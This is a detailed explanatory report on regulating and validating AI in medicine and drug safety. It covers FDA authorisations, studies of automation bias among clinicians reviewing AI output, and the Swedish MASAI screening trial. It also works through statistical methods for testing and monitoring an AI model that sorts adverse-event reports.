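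A full report is also much harder to test than ChestLink's verdict that an X-ray is normal, because it may contain a dozen statements about the heart, the lungs, the position of a tube and any change since the last scan. If each statement were right 99% of the time and the errors were independent, about 11% of reports would contain at least one mistake. Writing "left lung" instead of "right lung" could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong side.

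By September 2026, FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive. FDA has given its breakthrough designation to several programs that draft radiology reports. The designation speeds up FDA's work with a company but does not allow the company to sell the product. Aidoc received one in June for a program that drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announced another in November.

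A device can use a foundation model without being generative. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) describes a program that FDA cleared to find and locate abnormalities such as lung nodules. Because the program points to findings in an image, its maker can test it much like older software.

Other regulators have gone further with supervised tools. In April 2025, VDE (2025), a German technical association, announced the EU certification of Prof. Valmed, which uses a language model to advise health professionals on diagnosis and treatment. In November 2026, a2z Radiology AI announced EU certification for software that detects 182 findings on CT scans. The company tested each finding separately against a pass mark set in advance. A hospital's reporting system can turn the findings into a draft report, but the radiologist still reviews the whole scan. FDA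 has not cleared the software.

South Korea has approved generative programs that draft chest X-ray reports. The first was AIRead-CXR in April 2026, according to The Biotech Review's *Beyond the Headline*. Kim (2026) reports in *DEEPNOID Inc. Receives Product Approval* that M4CXR followed in June.

For a 2025 position statement, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports*, 20 Korean chest radiologists reviewed 60 cases. They agreed that AI drafting was appropriate only for routine health screening in hospitals where a radiologist validates every report, according to the blogger jryoungw's summary in *AI-based report generation*. They reached no such agreement for emergency rooms or intensive care, where a quick draft might seem most useful but patients are sicker and images are harder to read.

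The United States lacks generative devices, and FDA does not count the diabetes app UpDoc as one. Patients talk to a language model, and the app tells them how much insulin to take without a clinician approving each dose. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the language model only handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. This is presumably the reason for FDA's position.

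The patient's clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for adjusting the dose. The clinician therefore approves the rule in advance instead of each result. FDA cleared the app in December 2025 as equivalent to an older dosing system. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely, but no clinical study. The fixed algorithm cannot produce a made-up dose, but the language model could still mistake a patient's "fifteen" for "fifty".

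FDA has also let some generative products reach patients through the TEMPO pilot, in which companies collect real-world data without first obtaining the usual authorisation. According to MedTech Dive, one participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone. No fixed algorithm can calculate the right reply to a distressed caller, so the service depends much more on what the model says and how quickly someone notices its mistakes.

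## How well does human review catch AI errors?

Many of the safeguards described so far work only if a person notices when the AI is wrong. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs and 200 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors leaves 20, and one who catches 40% leaves 120. Both can truthfully sign a statement that they reviewed every output, even though the second left six times as many errors.

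These figures assume that the reviewers never change a correct output. If they wrongly changed 1% of the 9,800 correct ones, they would add 98 mistakes.

Studies differ on how well clinicians catch AI errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a drop of nearly 90%. In Kenyan clinics, staff acted on more than half of the harmful suggestions a language model gave them.

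### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. Someone who sees the AI's answer first only has to look for a reason to reject it, instead of working out the answer themselves. A pathologist who would have graded a liver slide 2 on their own may see that the model graded it 3, notice a fair amount of scarring and accept the 3.

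People also miss more of what they rarely see, as CIOMS warns. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer sees 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists had detected 61% of the cancers in a set of mammograms during ordinary screening, where few women have cancer. When radiologists later read the set as part of a study in which cancer was common, they detected 81%, but they also raised far more false alarms. Someone who checks a good model probably catches fewer errors and raises fewer false alarms, because each correct output is a reason to expect the next one to be correct.

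Lack of time also makes errors harder to catch. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted note, according to *For the record*. At that speed, 10,000 outputs would take 750 hours. One reviewer given two working weeks would have 29 seconds per output. There is less direct evidence on time pressure than on the other two causes. One trial's registration record, published by Veeva, lists fatigue and pressure to work quickly among the likely causes of automation bias, but the investigators gave these as reasons for running the trial and did not test them.

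### Radiologists and pathologists shown wrong answers

In the best-known experiment, published in 2023 as *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. An AI system appeared to suggest a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

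| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. However, the researchers wrote the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI, and they made 30% of them wrong. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a real system with that error rate after a few weeks of using it.

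In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then the same images with real AI software at least six weeks later. The AI had missed a cancer in 14 cases. On those cases, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. They also moved their eyes around the images slightly less when they used it.

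The AI's false alarms did no such damage. In 14 cases it had marked something harmless, and the readers correctly cleared 39% of these cases with the AI and 21% without it. Readers can examine and dismiss a false mark, but nothing prompts them to look for a cancer the AI did not mark. The same may be true outside radiology. A safety officer who checks only the side-effect reports that a model marked as serious will see its false alarms, but not the serious cases it marked as minor.

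An AI's false alarms can mislead inexperienced readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for weak, bulging blood vessels in brain scans. Where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as normal with or without the AI.

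The harm from wrong AI answers can also be small. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists worked with and without a model. The model's answer was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Only 12 readings met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer, and accuracy improved more often than it fell. This result deserves at least as much weight as the mammogram experiments, which contained far more AI errors, because the model's error rate is much closer to what a sponsor would accept in a real trial.

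### Doctors working with language models

Under the EU AI Act, people who oversee AI should stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough to catch AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

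The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to half of the physicians. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

Citing published sources can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

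In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The physicians rated the sources themselves, so some may have called a source supportive because the answer had already persuaded them. Even so, checking that an AI-written statement has a plausible reference does not necessarily establish that the statement is true.

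Editing an AI's draft is closer to what regulatory staff do. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors properly, as epocrates reports. All but one sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

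All of these were simulations. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined real consultations in 16 Kenyan clinics, where staff could ask ChatGPT-4o for advice on a patient. Reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 records. Clinicians did not act on 48 of these (42%), partly adopted 42 and fully adopted 25. Follow-up found that no patient had been harmed as a result.

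Clinicians reject good advice too. The same research group later ran a randomised trial with 9,691 patients in those clinics, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most urgent alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 195 of the alerts, and the experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716 cases. The AI had no statistically significant effect on how often treatment failed. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may help them catch bad advice, but it would not stop them from ignoring good advice.

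### Do a person and an AI do better together than either alone?

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which statisticians consider small.

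Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people outperformed the AI, the two working together beat either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one study they use as an example, people sorting pictures of birds were 81% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In the same study, people spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

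Trials with language models have followed a similar pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4. Those physicians had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for the others, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points above the physicians without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. One likely reason access helped so little is that many physicians did not know how to use the model well.

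In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with the physician's and discussed the differences. The 70 physicians in the trial scored 82% to 85% with it and 75% with ordinary resources. The AI alone had the highest average, reported as 90% in one place in the paper and 87% in another, but its lead over the physicians who used it was not statistically significant.

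A human in the loop can therefore make a very accurate model slightly worse. AIM-NASH's two-point rule limits this effect, and the tests of the human-AI team that FDA requests would reveal it. But a reviewer might also notice a slide from the wrong organ, which could matter more than a small loss of accuracy on routine slides.

### Do reviewers lose their skill?

A reviewer who relies on AI for months may become worse at doing the task without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI for finding growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the AI arrived and 22.4% afterwards. Zhou (2025) discusses the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

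The study was observational, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Doctors may have been busier, for example. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI was introduced, from 795 to 1,382.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI, and measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

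| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group did significantly worse without it afterwards. But the trial included few doctors, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. Together, the two studies leave the question open.

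The answer matters for any plan that relies on people as a backup. EMA wants companies to be able to suspend a failing model. If the sponsor of the liver trial had to do this after its pathologists had spent two years approving the model's grades, they would immediately need to grade slides well without it.

### The Swedish trial that removed half of the double reading

The largest test of reducing human review is MASAI, a trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to screening with AI.

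In MASAI, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, according to Lund University. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Radiologists read every mammogram and decided which women to call back for more tests. ChestLink, by contrast, issues some normal chest X-ray reports without a radiologist.

In early results, the radiologists did 44% less reading and screening found 29% more cancers (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026). Standard screening requires two readings per woman, so a 44% cut implies that two radiologists read roughly one mammogram in eight.

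Finding more cancers is not enough to show that screening works better, because some might never have caused harm. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

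| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

ecancer describes the first row as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The trial does not establish that. The ratio between the groups was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI group's true rate could be a third lower or almost a fifth higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the result ruled out anything larger. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant.

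MASAI is strong evidence that AI can safely replace a second human reading of low-risk mammograms in a programme like Sweden's. The trial took place in a real screening service, where radiologists might easily have taken less care with mammograms that the AI had scored as low-risk, yet the results did not get worse. The trial cannot separate the effect of the AI's sorting from the effect of its marks on the images. It also does not support removing the remaining radiologist, because every group in the trial had at least one.

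### Is the requirement at fault, or the way people carry it out?

Some critics think rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies on government use of algorithms in a 2022 article. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt flawed systems. He wanted agencies to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

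Critics also worry about blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A pathologist who approved a thousand grades at 29 seconds each could become one. Sponsors stay legally responsible in drug development, which limits the problem, but they could still point to the pathologist's signature when an inspector asks what went wrong.

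Defenders of oversight reply that most experiments test a poor form of it. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the same 74 papers and found that most experiments never told participants whether their answers were right. Without that feedback, a reviewer cannot learn when the AI is unreliable. People did better with the AI in experiments that gave feedback, although the evidence is tentative because few researchers varied it deliberately.

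The experiments support the critics on the most common arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and clicks to accept it. A rule that requires only this offers much less protection than it appears to. But the dictated notes and the lung pathology trial show that review can work, and MASAI shows that companies can use less review without losing quality if they choose carefully where to apply it. Green's demand for evidence is compatible with both positions and resembles what FDA already proposes for the human-AI team.

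### What helps

A reviewer who records their own answer before seeing the AI's cannot copy it, and the company learns how often the two disagree. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study worked this way and improved a great deal, but they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted.

It is less clear whether seeing the AI's opinion second helps. Everett and colleagues randomly assigned physicians to see it either before or after forming their own, and found no significant difference in overall scores. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, perhaps because the AI outperformed them. Although the researchers had told the AI to analyse each case independently, the transcripts suggested that its analysis leaned towards the diagnosis the physician had already typed in. A company that wants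 two independent opinions should keep the person's answer from the model as well as the model's from the person.

**Warnings about particular answers.** In a 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in three of its recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

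That is about half of the loss in the earlier trial in Pakistan, though the two trials are not directly comparable. The lights may also work less well in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors on purpose, which gave other models a good chance of spotting them. Those models would probably do worse on mistakes that language models share.

AI explanations have a weaker record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), clinicians in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues became less accurate when they followed a biased AI, and pictures showing what the AI had looked at did not undo the harm.

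**Planted errors.** CIOMS suggests planting false outputs in training exercises. A company could also plant them in routine work to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Suppose it mixes 50 known errors into the 10,000 outputs, and the reviewer finds 20 of them and 80 real ones. The reviewer's catch rate is about 40%, so there were probably about 200 real errors, of which 120 remain. With only 50 planted errors, this estimate is rough, and the number remaining could be anywhere from about 70 to 210. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

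If the planted errors are easier to spot than the model's own mistakes, the company will overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch. Omissions are especially hard to imitate, and *For the record* notes that they are harder to spot because reviewers have to recognise what is absent. The company also has to remove every planted error before it uses the data.

MASAI is the best evidence for concentrating human effort on the cases most likely to need it. Suppose the model marks 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs as uncertain, these contain 150 of the 200 errors, and a person reviews only these. About one in seven of the outputs they review contains an error, instead of one in 50, and they can spend ten times as long on each in the same total time. If they catch 90% of those errors, 65 remain in the whole dataset.

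That is better than a tired reviewer who reads everything and leaves 120 errors, but worse than a careful one who leaves 20. No one will see the 50 errors that the model made with confidence. Only three of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis divided the work between people and AI in advance. The average result of those three was positive but far from statistically significant, so the evidence for this design in general is still much weaker than the evidence for it in breast screening.

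### Evidence from outside the clinic

Nearly all of these studies concern clinicians who interpret images or diagnose patients. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* acknowledges that its experimental evidence comes from mammograms, chest X-rays and pathology, and has to extrapolate even to ultrasound. Applying the findings to the checking of trial databases, toxicology reports or batch records is a much bigger extrapolation.

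Those reviewers usually have no patient waiting and can go back to the source documents, which should help them. But they also check long runs of similar, mostly correct entries, and a wrong number in a table looks the same as a right one. The physicians who edited AI-drafted messages are probably the closest comparison, and most of them missed errors.

Direct evidence is limited. In toxicology, Foster and colleagues compared predictions before and after expert review for only 17 compounds. In manufacturing, the best example comes from one consultant, Bhandari, who reports that one client's quality team missed a tool's faulty ratings for months.

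The experiments also contained far more errors than a sponsor would tolerate. The AI was wrong in 30% of the 40 test mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' study, in 22% of the drafted messages, and in half of the cases for the physicians in Pakistan who received planted errors. Reviewers might do better in real work, where the AI's mistakes may be less persuasive than those researchers select or write. They might also do worse, because after several hundred correct outputs in a row they may stop expecting mistakes.

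## How is an AI system validated when its outputs are not all reviewed?

When a company cannot review every output of an AI system, it has to show that the system is reliable. It does this by defining exactly what the system is for, testing it on new cases, limiting where it can be used and monitoring it after release. Manufacturers already validate processes such as sterilisation this way. The method suits AI models with a narrow task but is much harder to apply to general-purpose ones.

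A company that sells insulin and insulin pumps might receive 200,000 reports a year of possible side effects and pump faults, about 20,000 of them urgent, and use an AI model to mark each report urgent or routine. Safety officers would read the urgent ones the same day, and the routine ones would go into a database for statistical analysis. The company normally has 15 days to tell FDA about a serious, unexpected side effect of a drug, and 30 days to report a death or serious injury involving a device. If the model marks an urgent report as routine, the company could miss its legal deadline and warn patients late. Reading all 200,000 reports at five minutes each would take about ten people a full year.

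### Validating a process when nobody can inspect the product

A laboratory cannot tell whether a sealed syringe is sterile without opening and ruining it. Testing a few from each batch can easily miss contamination. If 1% of a batch were contaminated, a sample of 20 syringes would include no contaminated ones 82% of the time.

Manufacturers therefore validate the steriliser. In one common method, engineers place a million heat-resistant spores where heat arrives last and measure how long the heat takes to kill them all. They then run the steriliser for twice that time and record the temperature and duration for every batch.

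ISO 13485, now part of the US device rules, requires makers to validate any production process whose output they cannot or do not check afterwards. It also requires them to validate the software in their quality systems, which would include a program that sorts complaints about insulin pumps. Neither duty is new, as FDA considers the standard's requirements substantially similar to those in its old rules.

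Validating AI depends much more on the choice of test cases and on monitoring than validating sterilisation does. Heat kills spores at a steady rate, so engineers can calculate what a longer sterilisation cycle will do. No similar law lets them use a model's performance on 3,000 old reports to predict how well it will handle a new kind of pump fault.

### What the rules and guidance cover

FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) explains how device makers can validate such software, including AI tools. It does not cover software that is itself a medical device. FDA says testing alone is often not enough to show that software is fit for its intended use, so makers should also work to prevent faults during development.

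The amount of evidence FDA recommends depends on what would happen if the software failed. In one of its examples, a stock system orders materials and delivers them to the production line, where a qualified person checks them before use. The maker rates this as intermediate risk. If the software also does the checking, the risk is high, because the wrong material could end up in a device. FDA assumes the person would reject the wrong material. Reviewers often miss errors, so a company should measure how reliably they catch the wrong material before relying on their checks.

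Software that only logs and tracks complaints is generally not high-risk. The insulin company's model is different because it determines whether anyone promptly reads a report of a death. It resembles a program in another FDA example, which prompts staff to decide whether faulty products already on sale need a correction or recall. If that program failed, a necessary recall might never start, so the maker writes a detailed test script covering the ways it could fail and repeats the tests in different scenarios.

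Two other FDA documents concern AI inside devices, such as a pump that predicts low blood sugar. One explains how makers can plan updates in advance. The other is a draft on managing AI devices throughout their lives, according to Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*. It covers design, development, deployment and maintenance, and what to include in an application (Morrison Foerster, 2025). FDA put the final version on the B-list, the lower-priority part of its guidance agenda. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, according to Chen (2026), in *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*.

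Industry has written its own guidance. GAMP (good automated manufacturing practice) is a framework from the engineering society ISPE that many drug companies use to validate computer systems. ISPE (2025) published a 290-page GAMP guide to AI in July 2025. In *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems*, Stockton, Staib and Heitmann (2025) recall that companies had been asking "how, if at all, AI could be validated". The guide covers suppliers, data, testing, monitoring with live data, and what to do after an incident.

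| Document | Status | Does it apply to the sorting model? |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's device quality-system rule | Binding; current version in force since February 2026 | Yes, for reports about pumps |
| FDA's software assurance guidance | Final but nonbinding; current version from February 2026 | Yes, for reports about pumps |
| FDA's guidance on change control plans | Final but nonbinding; current version from August 2025 | No, it covers AI inside devices |
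| FDA's guidance on AI-enabled device software | Draft from January 2025 | No, it covers AI inside devices |
| ISPE's GAMP guide to AI | Voluntary industry guidance from July 2025 | Yes |
| CIOMS's report on AI in drug safety | Voluntary guidance from December 2025 | Yes, for reports about insulin |

The insulin reports have the least official guidance, although general drug safety rules still apply. Bioprocess Online's *New ISPE Framework Targets Uncertainty In Pharma's AI Deployment* lists drug safety among the fields that have lacked consistent, practical advice on AI.

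### Intended use, requirements and records

"Sort reports by urgency" is too vague to test, so the company has to define an urgent report, for example as one that describes a death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability, a birth defect, or a pump fault that could cause any of these. It also has to list the products, the languages and the ways reports arrive.

A diabetes specialist would add less obvious cases, such as a patient who writes "my husband had to give me juice." That patient may be describing severe low blood sugar, which doctors define by the need for another person's help. The message contains no alarming words, so someone without medical training might call it routine.

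The company then turns the intended use into requirements it can check. For example, the model might have to miss fewer than 1% of urgent reports, return "undecided" when the text is too short to judge, and store its version number with every answer. CIOMS recommends taking human performance into account when setting such limits, so the company should first measure how many urgent reports its staff miss.

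A limit of 1% would allow 200 missed reports a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on which reports are missed. If 50 patients report the same pump fault and the model misses 1% of reports at random, the company will almost certainly see at least 48 of them. But if the patients all write that the pump "went quiet" and the model treats the phrase as harmless, the company could miss all 50. A medical expert has to decide which kinds of report the model must never miss, because an average miss rate doesn't show which kinds are being missed.

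The company also documents where the training reports came from, who labelled them, how it chose the model and which faults it found during development. CIOMS notes that reporting habits vary over time and between countries, organisations and types of reporter. With a record of the training data, someone can later see, for example, that nearly all of it came from doctors, while most new reports come from patients.

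### How many test reports does a company need?

If a model misses a share *p* of urgent reports, the chance that it catches *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. When *p* is 1% and *n* is 300, that chance is about 5%. So if the model catches all 300 urgent reports in a test, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the company would need a test in which the model catches about 3,000 in a row. As a rule of thumb, when the model misses none, the upper limit on the miss rate is three divided by the number of urgent reports in the test.

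All 300 reports have to be urgent, because a random sample of 300 would contain only about 30 urgent ones, which is far too few.

A test that allows no misses is simple, but it often rejects good models. The table shows four tests, each of which gives 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%.

| Urgent reports in the test | Misses allowed | Chance that a model with a 0.1% miss rate passes | Chance that a model with a 0.5% miss rate passes |
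|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 74% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 39% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 46% |

A company with a very good model therefore has a reason to pay for a larger test. It must choose the size beforehand, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it adds reports after each failed test until the model passes.

The same calculation gives weaker assurance for small groups of patients. If a system catches all 300 urgent reports, of which 30 concern children and six concern pregnant women, the test shows that its miss rate is below about 1% overall, about 10% for children and about 40% for pregnant women.

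To test the model on pregnant women as thoroughly as on everyone else, the company would need 300 urgent reports about them. It receives about 400 a year, so it would have to set aside nine months' worth of reports for the test and could not use those to train the model. Testing many groups also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If the model really missed 1% of urgent reports in each of ten groups, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one group would show no misses in 300 reports.

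The test reports also need to be independent of each other. A patient, a nurse and a pharmacist may all report the same event in similar words. If 300 test reports described 30 events, they would provide little more evidence than 30 separate reports. The company should also remove duplicates before dividing the data, or the same event may appear in both the training and test sets. The EU's draft Annex 22 for drug factories has similar rules to keep test data separate.

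Finally, the labels have to be right. If experts labelled 300 test reports urgent and 1% of them were not, a perfect model would appear to miss three and would fail a test that allows no misses. Experts therefore need to recheck every apparent miss. They should also recheck some reports where they agreed with the model, because otherwise they would correct only the labels that lowered its score.

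### Limits on operation and a way back to people

A test measures the model's performance only on the kinds of report it contained, so the company should restrict the model to those. It could have a person review every report in an untested language, and every report about a newly launched pump for the first six months. It could also have conventional software send any report that contains words such as "died" or "coma" to a safety officer, whatever the model's output. These rules catch some dangerous mistakes even if the model stops working properly.

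CIOMS wants companies to include important AI systems in their business continuity plans. The insulin company receives about 550 reports a day, and reading them all takes about 46 hours, a day's work for six people. Reading the 55 urgent ones takes less than five hours. If the company has kept only one safety officer to read urgent reports, it cannot turn the model off without a backup. The backup could be trained staff or a contractor on call, or a cruder way of sorting that sends more reports to people. The company should also practise switching to it.

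### What happens after an update?

A test result applies to the version that the company tested. If the company retrains the model on new reports, the new version may be better on average but still miss something that the old one caught.

FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan for AI inside devices. The maker submits the plan with its original application, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the benefits and risks. If FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each. The August 2025 guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). An earlier final version, from December 2024, had added a section on version control (RAPS, 2024). According to Covington, FDA authorised the first such plans as early as 2020, several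 years before Congress gave it explicit authority.

The insulin company doesn't need FDA's permission to update its sorting model, but it could write a similar plan. The plan might allow staff to retrain the model every three months if each retrained version passes the same kind of test. Adding a language or letting the model close reports by itself would change the intended use and require a full new validation.

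Comparing two versions can take much less work than testing a model from scratch. Suppose the company runs both versions on 100,000 recent reports and the versions disagree about 400. Experts need to read only those 400 to learn which version misses fewer urgent reports, because when the versions agree, both are right or both are wrong.

Suppose the new version moved 150 of the 400 reports from urgent to routine, and experts find that ten of these really were urgent. It moved the other 250 from routine to urgent, and 40 of these really were urgent. The new version therefore misses 30 fewer urgent reports than the old one. But if eight of the ten urgent reports it newly misses concern babies, the company should probably not release it. The comparison also cannot detect urgent reports that both versions miss, so the company still needs periodic independent tests.

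### Monitoring a model that nobody has changed

A model can get worse without an update, for instance if patients start reporting through a new app and write shorter messages. Lenz points out that US device rules require makers to verify a product again after a design change, but not when only the incoming data change. FDA's discussion paper on generative devices suggests repeating benchmark tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples, and watching for a decline in performance.

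Software can do some of the monitoring without experts by tracking the length and language of the reports and the share that the model marks urgent. If that share drops from 10% to 7% in a month, something has probably changed. A Mondaq article on FDA's 2025 request for comments about how AI devices perform in real use suggests that a maker could combine automatic alerts for data drift with regular reviews by radiologists.

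The insulin company could similarly have an expert read 300 random reports each month from the 15,000 or so that the model marks routine. The table shows how often that sample would contain at least one urgent report that the model missed.

| Share of urgent reports that the model misses | Misses per month | Chance that the sample contains at least one | Chance that it contains at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
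| 1% | 17 | 28% | 4% |
| 5% | 83 | 81% | 50% |
| 10% | 167 | 96% | 85% |

A small monthly sample will usually reveal a collapse in performance but often miss a gradual decline. If a single miss triggered a full investigation, the company would investigate three or four times a year even if the model was performing as it should. If it waited for two misses in a month, it would rarely raise a false alarm, but it would overlook a fivefold rise in the miss rate half the time. The company could read more reports, or combine results over several months and accept finding problems later.

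### Does the method work for general-purpose models?

The company could use a large language model from an AI developer instead of training its own. If the company accepts only the answers "urgent", "routine" and "undecided", it can count the misses as before, and 300 correct answers are as strong evidence as 300 from any other model. If the model sometimes gives different answers for the same report, the test still shows how often it is wrong, but a report it sorted correctly once may be sorted differently next time.

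This counting no longer works if the company also asks the model to summarise each report. A summary can leave out the patient's other medicines, confuse two dates or make a suspicion sound like a diagnosis. Experts would have to judge how much each fault matters, and they would often disagree. FDA's idea of assessing generative devices somewhat as medical schools assess doctors is an attempt to handle such tasks.

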